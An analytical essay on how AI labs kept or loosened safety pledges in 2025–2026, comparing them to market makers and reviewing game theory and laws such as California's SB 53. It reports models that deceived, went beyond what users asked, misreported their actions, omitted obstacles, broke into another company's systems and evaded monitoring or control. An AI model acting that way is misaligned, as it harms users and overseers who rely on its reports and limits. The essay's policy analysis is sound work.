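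A lab that revises its rules just as a model reaches a threshold invites suspicion, but the direction of the changes OpenAI has described is more reassuring. It wants stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, while the existing framework concentrates on what a model can do and the safeguards around it. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, proposing that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough, and is already used in industries such as aviation. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to formalise these practices.

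*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives more detail on OpenAI's proposed safety principles for frontier training. Several senior executives would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety in their performance reviews, and training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. The veto is the most useful of these ideas, since under the 2025 framework the chief executive can decide without the Safety Advisory Group. But every executive with a veto would work for the company that wants the run to go ahead.

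The promise to pause depends on whether a new framework keeps the instruction to halt at the Critical level. OpenAI has now trained and sold a Critical model, so that instruction looks out of date, and the company could reasonably replace it with conditions for continuing. This change would describe OpenAI's conduct more accurately, but it would also remove the company's strictest pause commitment.

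The instruction also applies to AI that automates AI research. In that category, a model is Critical if it can do a research scientist's work better than people can, or if it helps OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. A halt at that point would be a much greater sacrifice than it was for Astra, because the company would be giving up the faster research.

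Press reports also raised doubts about who applies the framework. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July and had described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). It said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The newspaper had not withdrawn its report as of 18 August.

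Neither side disputes that specialists within existing teams are now responsible for biological and cyber risks, so they disagree largely about whether that amounts to breaking up the team. A divided team might miss dangers that involve several areas at once, such as a model that hacks its way around the company's own monitoring. But OpenAI flagged Astra about a week after the reported change, so the reorganisation did not stop it from applying the framework in that case.

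### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that Jain blamed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked for. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, added that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authority and whether it reported its own actions accurately.

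Here, unlike with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave up a planned launch. It was days or weeks away, according to Zeff's (2026) Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. OpenAI chose to work on making later models safer instead of repairing this one.

Cancelling the model was a smaller sacrifice than it might seem, because OpenAI had other new models to sell. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier the same month, and two other GPT-6 models only the week before. The faults would also have annoyed customers, because people who let an AI agent work unsupervised need to know what it did and don't want it using outside services without permission. Cancelling the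 model therefore made sense for product quality as well as safety.

Public opinion also gave OpenAI a reason to cancel the launch. The four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace about two weeks before the cancellation, and six companies signed the White House accord the day after it. Launching a model it knew to be more deceptive would have embarrassed OpenAI that week. Embarrassment is supposed to enforce voluntary pledges, and this case suggests it can, at least when the public is paying attention and a good substitute is already on sale.

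The framework may also have barred the release. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so it was presumably Critical too, and a Critical model needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour. OpenAI's examples of acceptable evidence include minimal signs of deception. But Jain attributed the decision to the drop in test scores and the model's unreliability, which suggests that OpenAI was applying a broader standard of its own.

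That standard leaves room for judgement. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. OpenAI added instructions to its coding tool that made these omissions much rarer, and went ahead with the release. So it will accept some decline in honesty if it thinks the problem is small or easy to reduce, but outsiders do not know how much decline it would accept.

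OpenAI has since written, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November), that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. In a later post, summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman said that pausing the training and testing of their most capable models had hurt the company competitively. They proposed that all labs should have to show their safeguards work before crossing agreed thresholds, but did not say where the first threshold should be or how a lab would pass it. Altman and Brockman had a reason to stress the competitive harm, since it supports their case for rules that would also bind their rivals. But a company that expected to pause alone whenever necessary would have less need of such rules.

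### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had the least to do with a pledge. The company judged that the model was a leap in hacking ability and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause, and the policy in force in April did not require it to hold the model back.

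This supports the company's assurance that it could still show restraint without the promise. It is weaker evidence of restraint under pressure, because Anthropic seems to have been ahead, and a lab with a lead can wait without losing customers to a better product. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In February, OpenAI had released the first of its models that it rated High for hacking, one level below Critical, and it kept launching new ones.

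Holding back a model that is good at hacking can also work without anyone else's cooperation. If defenders get the model first, they can fix flaws before attackers have a comparable tool, and this head start lasts until a rival releases one. By contrast, Anthropic argued that the pause it had abandoned would achieve little while other labs kept racing.

The restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. (Three days later the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models.) Anthropic thus gave up about two months of general sales of its best model, then kept some protection in place even though this meant worse service for some users.

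Two months may not have been long enough for the defenders. In November, *Infosecurity Magazine* reported that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Many of those 4,866 were probably still open five months after a similar model had gone on sale.

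## How far lab pledges resemble paid liquidity

If labs treat safety pledges the way paid market makers treat their quotes, they would probably keep a pledge while doing so is easy and weaken it when a rival pulls ahead. Several labs would probably weaken their pledges at about the same time because they face the same pressure. Pledges that attract customers, staff or goodwill would probably last longest.

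### The record since 2025

Three more lapses bear on these predictions. Gallagher describes them in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks changes to labs' safety policies.

xAI's finished framework barred it from releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later xAI model scored 49%.

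In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for hacking ability. The company acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard its framework set for safeguards against misbehaviour by the model. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test.

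A week later Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini model. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that its safety tests of that model still applied. It later said it had run extra tests before the launch.

The table sets these lapses beside cases from earlier sections, including three in which a lab held something back.

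| Date | Change | Rivals' position | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without its safety report | Three rivals had released major models in the previous five weeks | The release was "experimental" |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds a competitor clause | Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March | A rival might release a dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
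| May 2025 | Anthropic narrows its rule on theft by insiders | OpenAI and Google had released new models that spring | Theft was not the main danger |
| August 2025 | xAI exceeds its own limit on lying | OpenAI had released GPT-5 that month | The limit did not cover coding models |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex with disputed safeguards | Anthropic released Opus 4.6 the same day | The framework's wording was ambiguous |
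| 12 February 2026 | Google updates Deep Think, citing older tests | OpenAI and Anthropic had released models a week earlier | The older tests still applied |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause | OpenAI and Google had released new models that month | Ambiguous tests, politics, and rivals who would not stop |
| July 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Anthropic saw no need for a pause of its own | Its models had broken into other companies' systems |
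| September 2026 | OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | The biggest labs had just endorsed a slower pace | Deception, and going beyond what users asked |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays training its next model | OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra that month | More time for security and alignment |

Labs did keep the pledges that were easy to keep. Anthropic wrote that it had put its ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, and it kept them when it withdrew its promise to pause. But almost any theory of promises predicts that people keep the easy ones, so this is weak evidence that lab pledges resemble paid liquidity.

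The timing of rivals' releases is also weaker evidence than it looks. In all seven cases where a lab loosened or arguably missed a pledge, a rival had recently released a strong model. But if a lab has three close rivals that each release four major models a year at random times, there is about a 68% chance on any given date that at least one of them has released a model in the past five weeks. A lab that changed its policies on random dates would therefore usually seem to be responding to a rival.

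The stated reasons are a better guide, and only two of the seven mention rivals, though labs have an incentive to leave rivals out. Still, the most important change came slowly. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he began pushing for Anthropic's rewrite in February 2025, a year before it took effect. Paid traders left the market within minutes in 2010, whereas Anthropic behaved more like a firm that decides while markets are calm not to quote prices in the next crash.

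The lapses come in bunches. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each loosened or missed a commitment between late March and mid-May 2025, and again within three weeks in February 2026. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, written in May 2025, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's time for safety testing had shrunk from months to days. The study of extreme price movements found that high-frequency traders also pull back together when many shares fall at once. They probably do so because they reach similar limits.

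However, labs have other reasons to move together. Many published or updated their frameworks around the Paris summit of February 2025, and they tend to release new generations of models at about the same time. They have also moved together towards caution. In September 2026, four of them endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

The evidence on which pledges last is mixed. Outsiders could not see how much computing power OpenAI gave its safety team or how well most labs guarded their model weights, and labs did badly on both. Labs have done better at restraint that the public can see. But Anthropic also kept its limits on military use even when this lost it a contract. Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes does not.

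### The lab's sum

A lab deciding whether to keep a pledge can make an estimate like the market maker's:

gain from keeping a pledge = customers' trust + staff who stay + legal trouble avoided − sales lost to the delay

Amodei describes how trust can bring in staff. He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates cite the practice to show that they fit in, which would make it look more valuable to recruiters than it is.

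In this illustrative example, a lab sells $1 billion of AI services a week, and its pledge requires it to delay a new model by twelve weeks. Keeping the pledge is worth $500 million to the lab: $200 million from customers who value its reliability, $200 million from not having to replace researchers who would have resigned, and $100 million from a lower risk of lawsuits.

In a quiet period, each week of delay costs the lab 1% of a week's sales, or $10 million. In a pressure spike, a rival releases a clearly better model and customers start to leave. The lab loses 1% of its sales in the first week, 2% in the second, and so on up to 12% in the twelfth. After it launches, it wins the customers back at the same pace. The market maker's figures come from the earlier example of a $50 share.

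| | Market maker, calm minute | Market maker, panic minute | Lab, quiet period | Lab, pressure spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Cents per share | Cents per share | $ million | $ million |
| Reward for staying or keeping the pledge | +1.15 | +10.15 | +500 | +500 |
| Cost | −0.90 | −24.00 | −120 | −1,440 |
| Result | +0.25 | −13.85 | +380 | −940 |

A lab and a paid liquidity provider would both keep their promises in ordinary times and drop them under pressure. When competitive pressure spikes, the lab's loss grows with the square of the delay, because a longer delay drives away more customers and takes longer to repair. A two-week delay would cost $40 million, and a seven-week delay $490 million, just under the reward. A year's delay would cost about $27 billion, and the lab would lose half its customers.

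This may be why labs accept short delays and avoid open-ended ones. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. In November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and said it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei's proposed speed limit also fits this pattern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that he wants labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one. No law requires this, but Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. The wait delays research instead of sales, but a rival that does not wait gains a little more each day.

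The most doubtful assumption is that the reward stays fixed. An exchange sets a rebate in advance, but a lab may earn more trust by giving something up in public than by keeping a pledge nobody notices. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the company announced the delay. For a company worth more than $1 trillion, that is a gain of tens of billions of dollars, far more than any loss in the table.

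One morning's trading is weak evidence, though. Rumours had spread that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which might also have attracted buyers. Delaying training also doesn't take any current product off sale. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

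### Pledges in a model race

Economists and computer scientists can study promises like these with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled two developers racing for a prize. Each developer works either safely or unsafely throughout. Their main settings were:

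- **Length and prize.** A safe developer needs 100 rounds of work on average to win a prize of 10,000. Developers who finish together share it.
- **Income along the way.** The two developers also split 4 units in each round, in proportion to their speed.
- **Precautions.** Working safely costs 1 unit a round. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and an unsafe one at 1.5.
- **Risk.** An unsafe developer may suffer a disaster that wipes out all its gains. Han and colleagues varied the probability of this from low to high.

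Suppose the chance of disaster is 50%. If both developers work safely, each earns an average of 51 units a round: 50 from its half of the prize and 2 from its share of the income, less 1 for precautions. A developer that works unsafely against a safe rival finishes in two-thirds of the time, so it would average 152.4 units a round without the risk, and gets half of that with it. The four possible results are:

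| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Developer works safely | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer works unsafely | 76.2 | 38.5 |

With these settings, when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, each developer does better by working unsafely whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both worked safely. Below that range, the developers together earn more by taking the risk. Above it, they work safely even without rules.

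Han and colleagues then let developers promise each other to work safely. A promise takes effect only if both developers make it, and a developer that refuses may take risks without punishment. If a developer promises and then cheats, its rival or an outside institution can slow it down. The simulation follows 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing best and occasionally try something new.

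Promises with penalties worked well at every level of risk. When the risk was low, most developers declined to promise and took the risk openly. In the lower part of the range where the conflict arises, the most successful developers made the promise, kept it and punished cheats. At higher levels of risk, most worked safely without promising anything. Punishing all unsafe work, even by developers who had promised nothing, discouraged risks worth taking.

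Without a penalty, a developer that promises and cheats earns 76.2 instead of 51, so the promise changes nothing. A penalty of one unit of speed cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, which is slower than a safe rival. A penalty of half a unit only brings the cheat down to the safe speed, and the cheat still gains by skipping precautions. Han and colleagues found that safe behaviour was less common with the smaller penalty. Cheats also survived when punishing a rival greatly slowed the punisher. A developer that gave up a full unit of its own speed to punish a rival would stop moving altogether.

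The winning strategy works safely only with a partner that has also promised to, races against anyone that refuses, and punishes a partner that breaks its promise. Labs have offered something similar, but without the punishment. Anthropic, quoted by the legal analysis site Lawfare, said "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if others at the frontier verifiably did the same. None of the labs has any way to slow down a rival that breaks such a promise.

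The model is too simple to predict what labs will do. Its developers cannot change a promise partway through the race, and a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. When unsafe work comes out as "collectively" better, that means better for the developers, because the model leaves out effects on everyone else. Han and colleagues report that, as more developers join, the range in which safe work wins out by itself disappears.

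### Other explanations for the revisions

Labs might have revised their pledges even without competition. The tests may have been too immature, the rules unworkable, the legal risks too great or the politics too hostile.

Labs usually went ahead when they could not tell whether a model was dangerous, and what they stood to lose by waiting explains this better than the quality of their tests. The tests were immature. More than nine months after Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex also centered on an ability it could not measure well. But uncertainty does not determine which way to revise a rule, since a lab could also hold its model back until it can tell whether the model is dangerous.

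Karnofsky puts most weight on problems with the rules themselves. The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect future models from state-backed thieves, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of needing that protection within two years. He saw no plausible way to have it ready in time without a pause, potentially lasting years, or something close to one. He also thinks the rules pushed staff to focus on protecting model weights and neglect more ordinary security. That second complaint would be a good reason to revise the policy even if Anthropic had no rivals.

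But a rule that requires a long pause is unworkable only for a company that could not withstand one. Karnofsky says a slowdown might be right if the rest of the industry behaved similarly, but he doubts it would, because he believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. GovAI's researchers had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they worried less than others about the withdrawal.

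Legal exposure does not explain February's rewrite well, though it may explain how labs write their documents. Gallagher describes how Anthropic published a separate, thinner document to comply with California's law on safety frameworks shortly before the law took effect. The law therefore gave the company little reason to weaken its main policy two months later.

The dispute with the Pentagon explains the rollback even less. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* paired the two events in its headline, but the policy did not deal with military use. The broader political climate did matter, because without similar rules for every lab, Anthropic's pledge committed it to stopping alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow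 development without regulators' help.

Bad tests and badly designed rules gave labs sound reasons to revise their pledges, but competition better explains why so many of the revisions made it easier to continue development.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Market makers can withdraw a quote in milliseconds, and the exchange records when they do. A lab weakens a pledge by rewriting the document or by interpreting the existing one more loosely. Anthropic publishes each new version of its policy, usually with the changes marked, but at most labs changes are harder for outsiders to spot. Google's critics did not suspect that Deep Think was running on an unannounced model until Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later.

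Labs weaken pledges more slowly than trading firms withdraw from a market, so staff, journalists and officials have time to object before the change matters. But the slower pace also means a weakened pledge may stay weak. Many of the trading firms that left the market on 6 May 2010 came back that afternoon, whereas Anthropic has not restored its promise to pause.

The harm also falls on different people. When market makers leave, the losses fall mostly on people who chose to trade, and exchanges can cancel some of the worst trades afterwards. If a lab releases a model that helps someone spread a disease, the victims may never have used AI, and nobody can recall the model once copies are circulating. The lab's calculation above includes lawsuits but not the harm itself, so a lab could come out ahead while leaving the public much worse off.

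The two promises also require different things. A market maker has to keep risking its own money, and honouring that duty through a severe crash could bankrupt it in an afternoon. A lab has to refrain from doing something, and its losses build up over weeks, as the example shows, so it has time to see how serious they are and ask for help.

An exchange can also halt trading in a share for everyone, which no lab can do for AI training. The exchanges' computers enforce a five-minute halt, and no firm loses its place to a rival while it lasts. If one lab stops training, the others continue, and a joint halt would depend on outside inspectors. A Lawfare article argues that uncertainty about antitrust law also discourages labs from cooperating on safety. Labs therefore have to choose between stopping alone and not stopping, a choice market makers don't face during a halt.

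### Thresholds and stub quotes

A framework whose thresholds never bind can look like a stub quote, because it satisfies a commitment on paper and requires nothing in practice.

But a high threshold can be sincere, since thresholds for catastrophic harm should rarely be crossed. A market maker that posts a one-cent stub bid plainly doesn't want to buy, whereas a lab may sincerely believe that anything below its threshold is safe. A fair test is whether a model would cross the threshold before the harm becomes likely, and whether the lab acts when one does. One of xAI's models soon exceeded the company's numerical limit on lying, and xAI then said the limit did not apply. That is closer to cancelling a bid when a seller arrives than to posting a stub bid.

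Some thresholds also move, just as the automatic bids moved that Nasdaq's computers posted for market makers. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research three times in 2026. It still announced in November that it had met the threshold, which a firm trying only to avoid its own rule would not have done, but by then meeting it no longer required a pause.

Every share has a best bid, so regulators could deal with stub quotes by requiring market makers to quote within 8% of it. Nobody has a comparable measure of how far a model is from being dangerous, so an outsider cannot tell whether a lab has set its threshold close to the danger or, like a stub quote, far from it.

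## Laws that hold labs to their published frameworks

Until 2026, a lab that broke its own safety framework risked little more than embarrassment. A California law that took effect on 1 January 2026 requires the largest labs to follow the frameworks they publish. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has a stricter one.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations, including any later fine-tuning (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). Its main duties fall on "large" developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

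A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escape control.

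The framework has to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the security of model weights. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. The law sets no threshold of its own and never requires a pause, so a lab that intends to keep going whatever its tests find could say so in its framework and still comply.

Other duties make breaches easier to detect. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the steps it took under its framework. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any risk assessments of models it uses internally. It may not punish safety staff who report a violation to the authorities, and it must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

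Only the state's attorney general can sue for a breach, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

For the lab in the earlier example, which sells $1 billion of services a week, a $1 million penalty is about ten minutes of sales. The lab stood to lose $940 million by keeping its pledge through a twelve-week pressure spike. Even if a court counted each day as a separate violation, the penalties would total $84 million. The law adds to the embarrassment of breaking a framework, but its fines alone would rarely change a lab's decision to break one.

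### Following a text the lab can rewrite

The law lets a lab change its framework at any time without anyone's approval, even to weaken it. If the change is material, the lab must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. On a literal reading, a lab could loosen its rules on 1 March, release a model on 2 March that the old rules would have blocked, and publish the change on 31 March.

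Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. It published the new policy with its reasons, which is all the law would have required. Under SB 53, a lab can change its own commitments as long as it publishes each change within a month, as if a market maker could set its own maximum spread.

Labs can also choose which of their promises to put in the legal document. Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner framework to comply with the law. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet California and EU requirements, while keeping its older Preparedness Framework, which it says includes practices beyond what the law currently requires. A court might still decide that the older document qualifies as a framework under SB 53, which defines the term broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. If courts read the law narrowly,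 a lab's most demanding promises could remain voluntary.

Still, the law makes it harder to abandon a promise quietly. If a large developer drops a rule without saying so and then makes a misleading statement about its compliance, that statement is a second violation unless the developer made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it.

### The first accusations

The Midas Project made the first public accusation in February 2026, over the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said the group had misread its framework, as Fortune reported.

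The second accusation concerns a much clearer promise, made in OpenAI's May framework, to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had assigned no tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counted at least three breaches during the year.

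OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had tested the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had published the results. But according to the Midas Project, the framework does not assess loss of control, the danger OpenAI's models had demonstrated in July.

Anyone could spot the missing tiers, but the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on the meaning of an ambiguous sentence. The clearest commitments are the easiest to enforce, which gives labs a reason to write vague ones. By early December, no court had imposed a penalty under SB 53 for any of these releases.

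### The break-in that the law missed

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. OpenAI disclosed its models' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, though Constantin reports that this incident and similar ones at Anthropic and Meta fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules.

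The gap comes from the law's definitions. A loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a cyberattack only if the harm is catastrophic. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The late amendments narrowed several categories to incidents that caused harm. The law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, has since called its failure to cover the break-in a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

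On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development. An expert quoted by Fortune thought stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Safety and competitive advantage are both plausible motives. OpenAI had already begun to pay for this kind of monitoring, so a rule that made rivals pay too would reduce its disadvantage.

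California then sued OpenAI on 16 November, citing older laws against unfair competition and public nuisances on the cover of its complaint. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It adds that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A company that advertises precautions it does not take may be deceiving its customers, so a voluntary promise can lead to an unfair-competition claim even if no statute makes the promise binding.

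California wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make it give up profits from the risky ones. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The allegations are untested, but an order to change how OpenAI trains models would matter far more to the company than a $1 million fine.

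According to Washenko (2026), a new California bill, the Assure Act, would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an earlier draft of SB 53 that would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law dropped that requirement.

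### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's approach. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois passed its version in mid-2026. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many labs to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, which could give the three states the influence of a national regulator.

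The EU AI Act covers smaller models than California's law does. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's figure (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

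At that rate, the lab that sells $1 billion a week could be fined up to $1.56 billion. Keeping its pledge through the pressure spike would cost it $940 million, so it would do better to keep the pledge if it thought the chance of the maximum fine was above about 60%. This holds only if breaking the pledge also breaks the Act.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A signatory to that chapter must write a framework with measurable risk tiers and go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. It must also send each new version of the framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with an explanation of the changes. A lab can still weaken its framework, but the AI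 Office can conclude that the new version no longer satisfies the Act.

The code has no equivalent of OpenAI's competitor clause. A lab defines its risk tiers mainly by what its own model can do. The code lets a lab do less testing if its model is at least as safe as a "reference model", but the lab must know enough about that model's design and safeguards to compare the two. It will know this about its own earlier models but seldom about a rival's. Each lab writes its own test of acceptable risk, so a lab could try to make that test depend on rivals, and the AI Office would have to decide whether to allow it.

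### What negligence law adds

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already carry legal force in the United States, because courts judge negligence by what would have been reasonable. Published standards, including a lab's own framework, can help show what was reasonable.

If labs lower their standards together, a court can still reject the defence that each behaved like its peers. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owners had not fitted it with a working radio receiver, and few other owners had installed one. The court found the tugboat's owners at fault anyway, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo they lost.

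The same judge, Learned Hand, later put the idea as a formula, under which leaving out a precaution is careless if it would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $20 billion disaster by one in a thousand. Its expected benefit is $20 million, so a lab that skips it is careless. If the safeguard lowers the chance by only one in ten thousand, the benefit is $2 million and skipping it is not careless. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities confidently for AI, so both sides in a lawsuit could find experts to support them.

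Fear of a lawsuit can make a lab more careful, but after a catastrophe the company may be unable to pay damages. Plaintiffs can also quote an ambitious framework against the lab that published it, which gives labs another reason to promise less. However, complying with SB 53 does not excuse a lab from other legal duties, so a lab that follows a weak framework can still lose a negligence case.

### Washington's powers and proposals

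In 2026 the federal government called for voluntary cooperation but sometimes used compulsion. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and said it did not require licensing. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic had announced an expansion of Project Glasswing ten days earlier, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

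An October analysis on Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, but no conditions have been published. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so a lab cannot tell in advance what would trigger another withdrawal. The episode did show that the government can take a model off the market within days, which none of the state laws provides for.

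Three proposals in Congress would put such powers on a clearer footing. The newsletter Transformer compared them on 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what they would require of labs:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
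- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make labs get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to outsiders. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

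None of them had become law by early December. A comprehensive federal bill that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported was still before Congress in November (Barmann, 2026). KPMG (2026) warns that the administration may use an earlier executive order to challenge some state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. A weak federal law that displaced the state ones could therefore leave labs with fewer duties than they have now.

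### Why labs cannot simply agree to slow down

US antitrust law lets a lab slow down on its own but forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement to limit output much like an agreement to fix prices. If one lab delays a model on condition that another does the same, customers could claim that the deal deprived them of a better or cheaper product.

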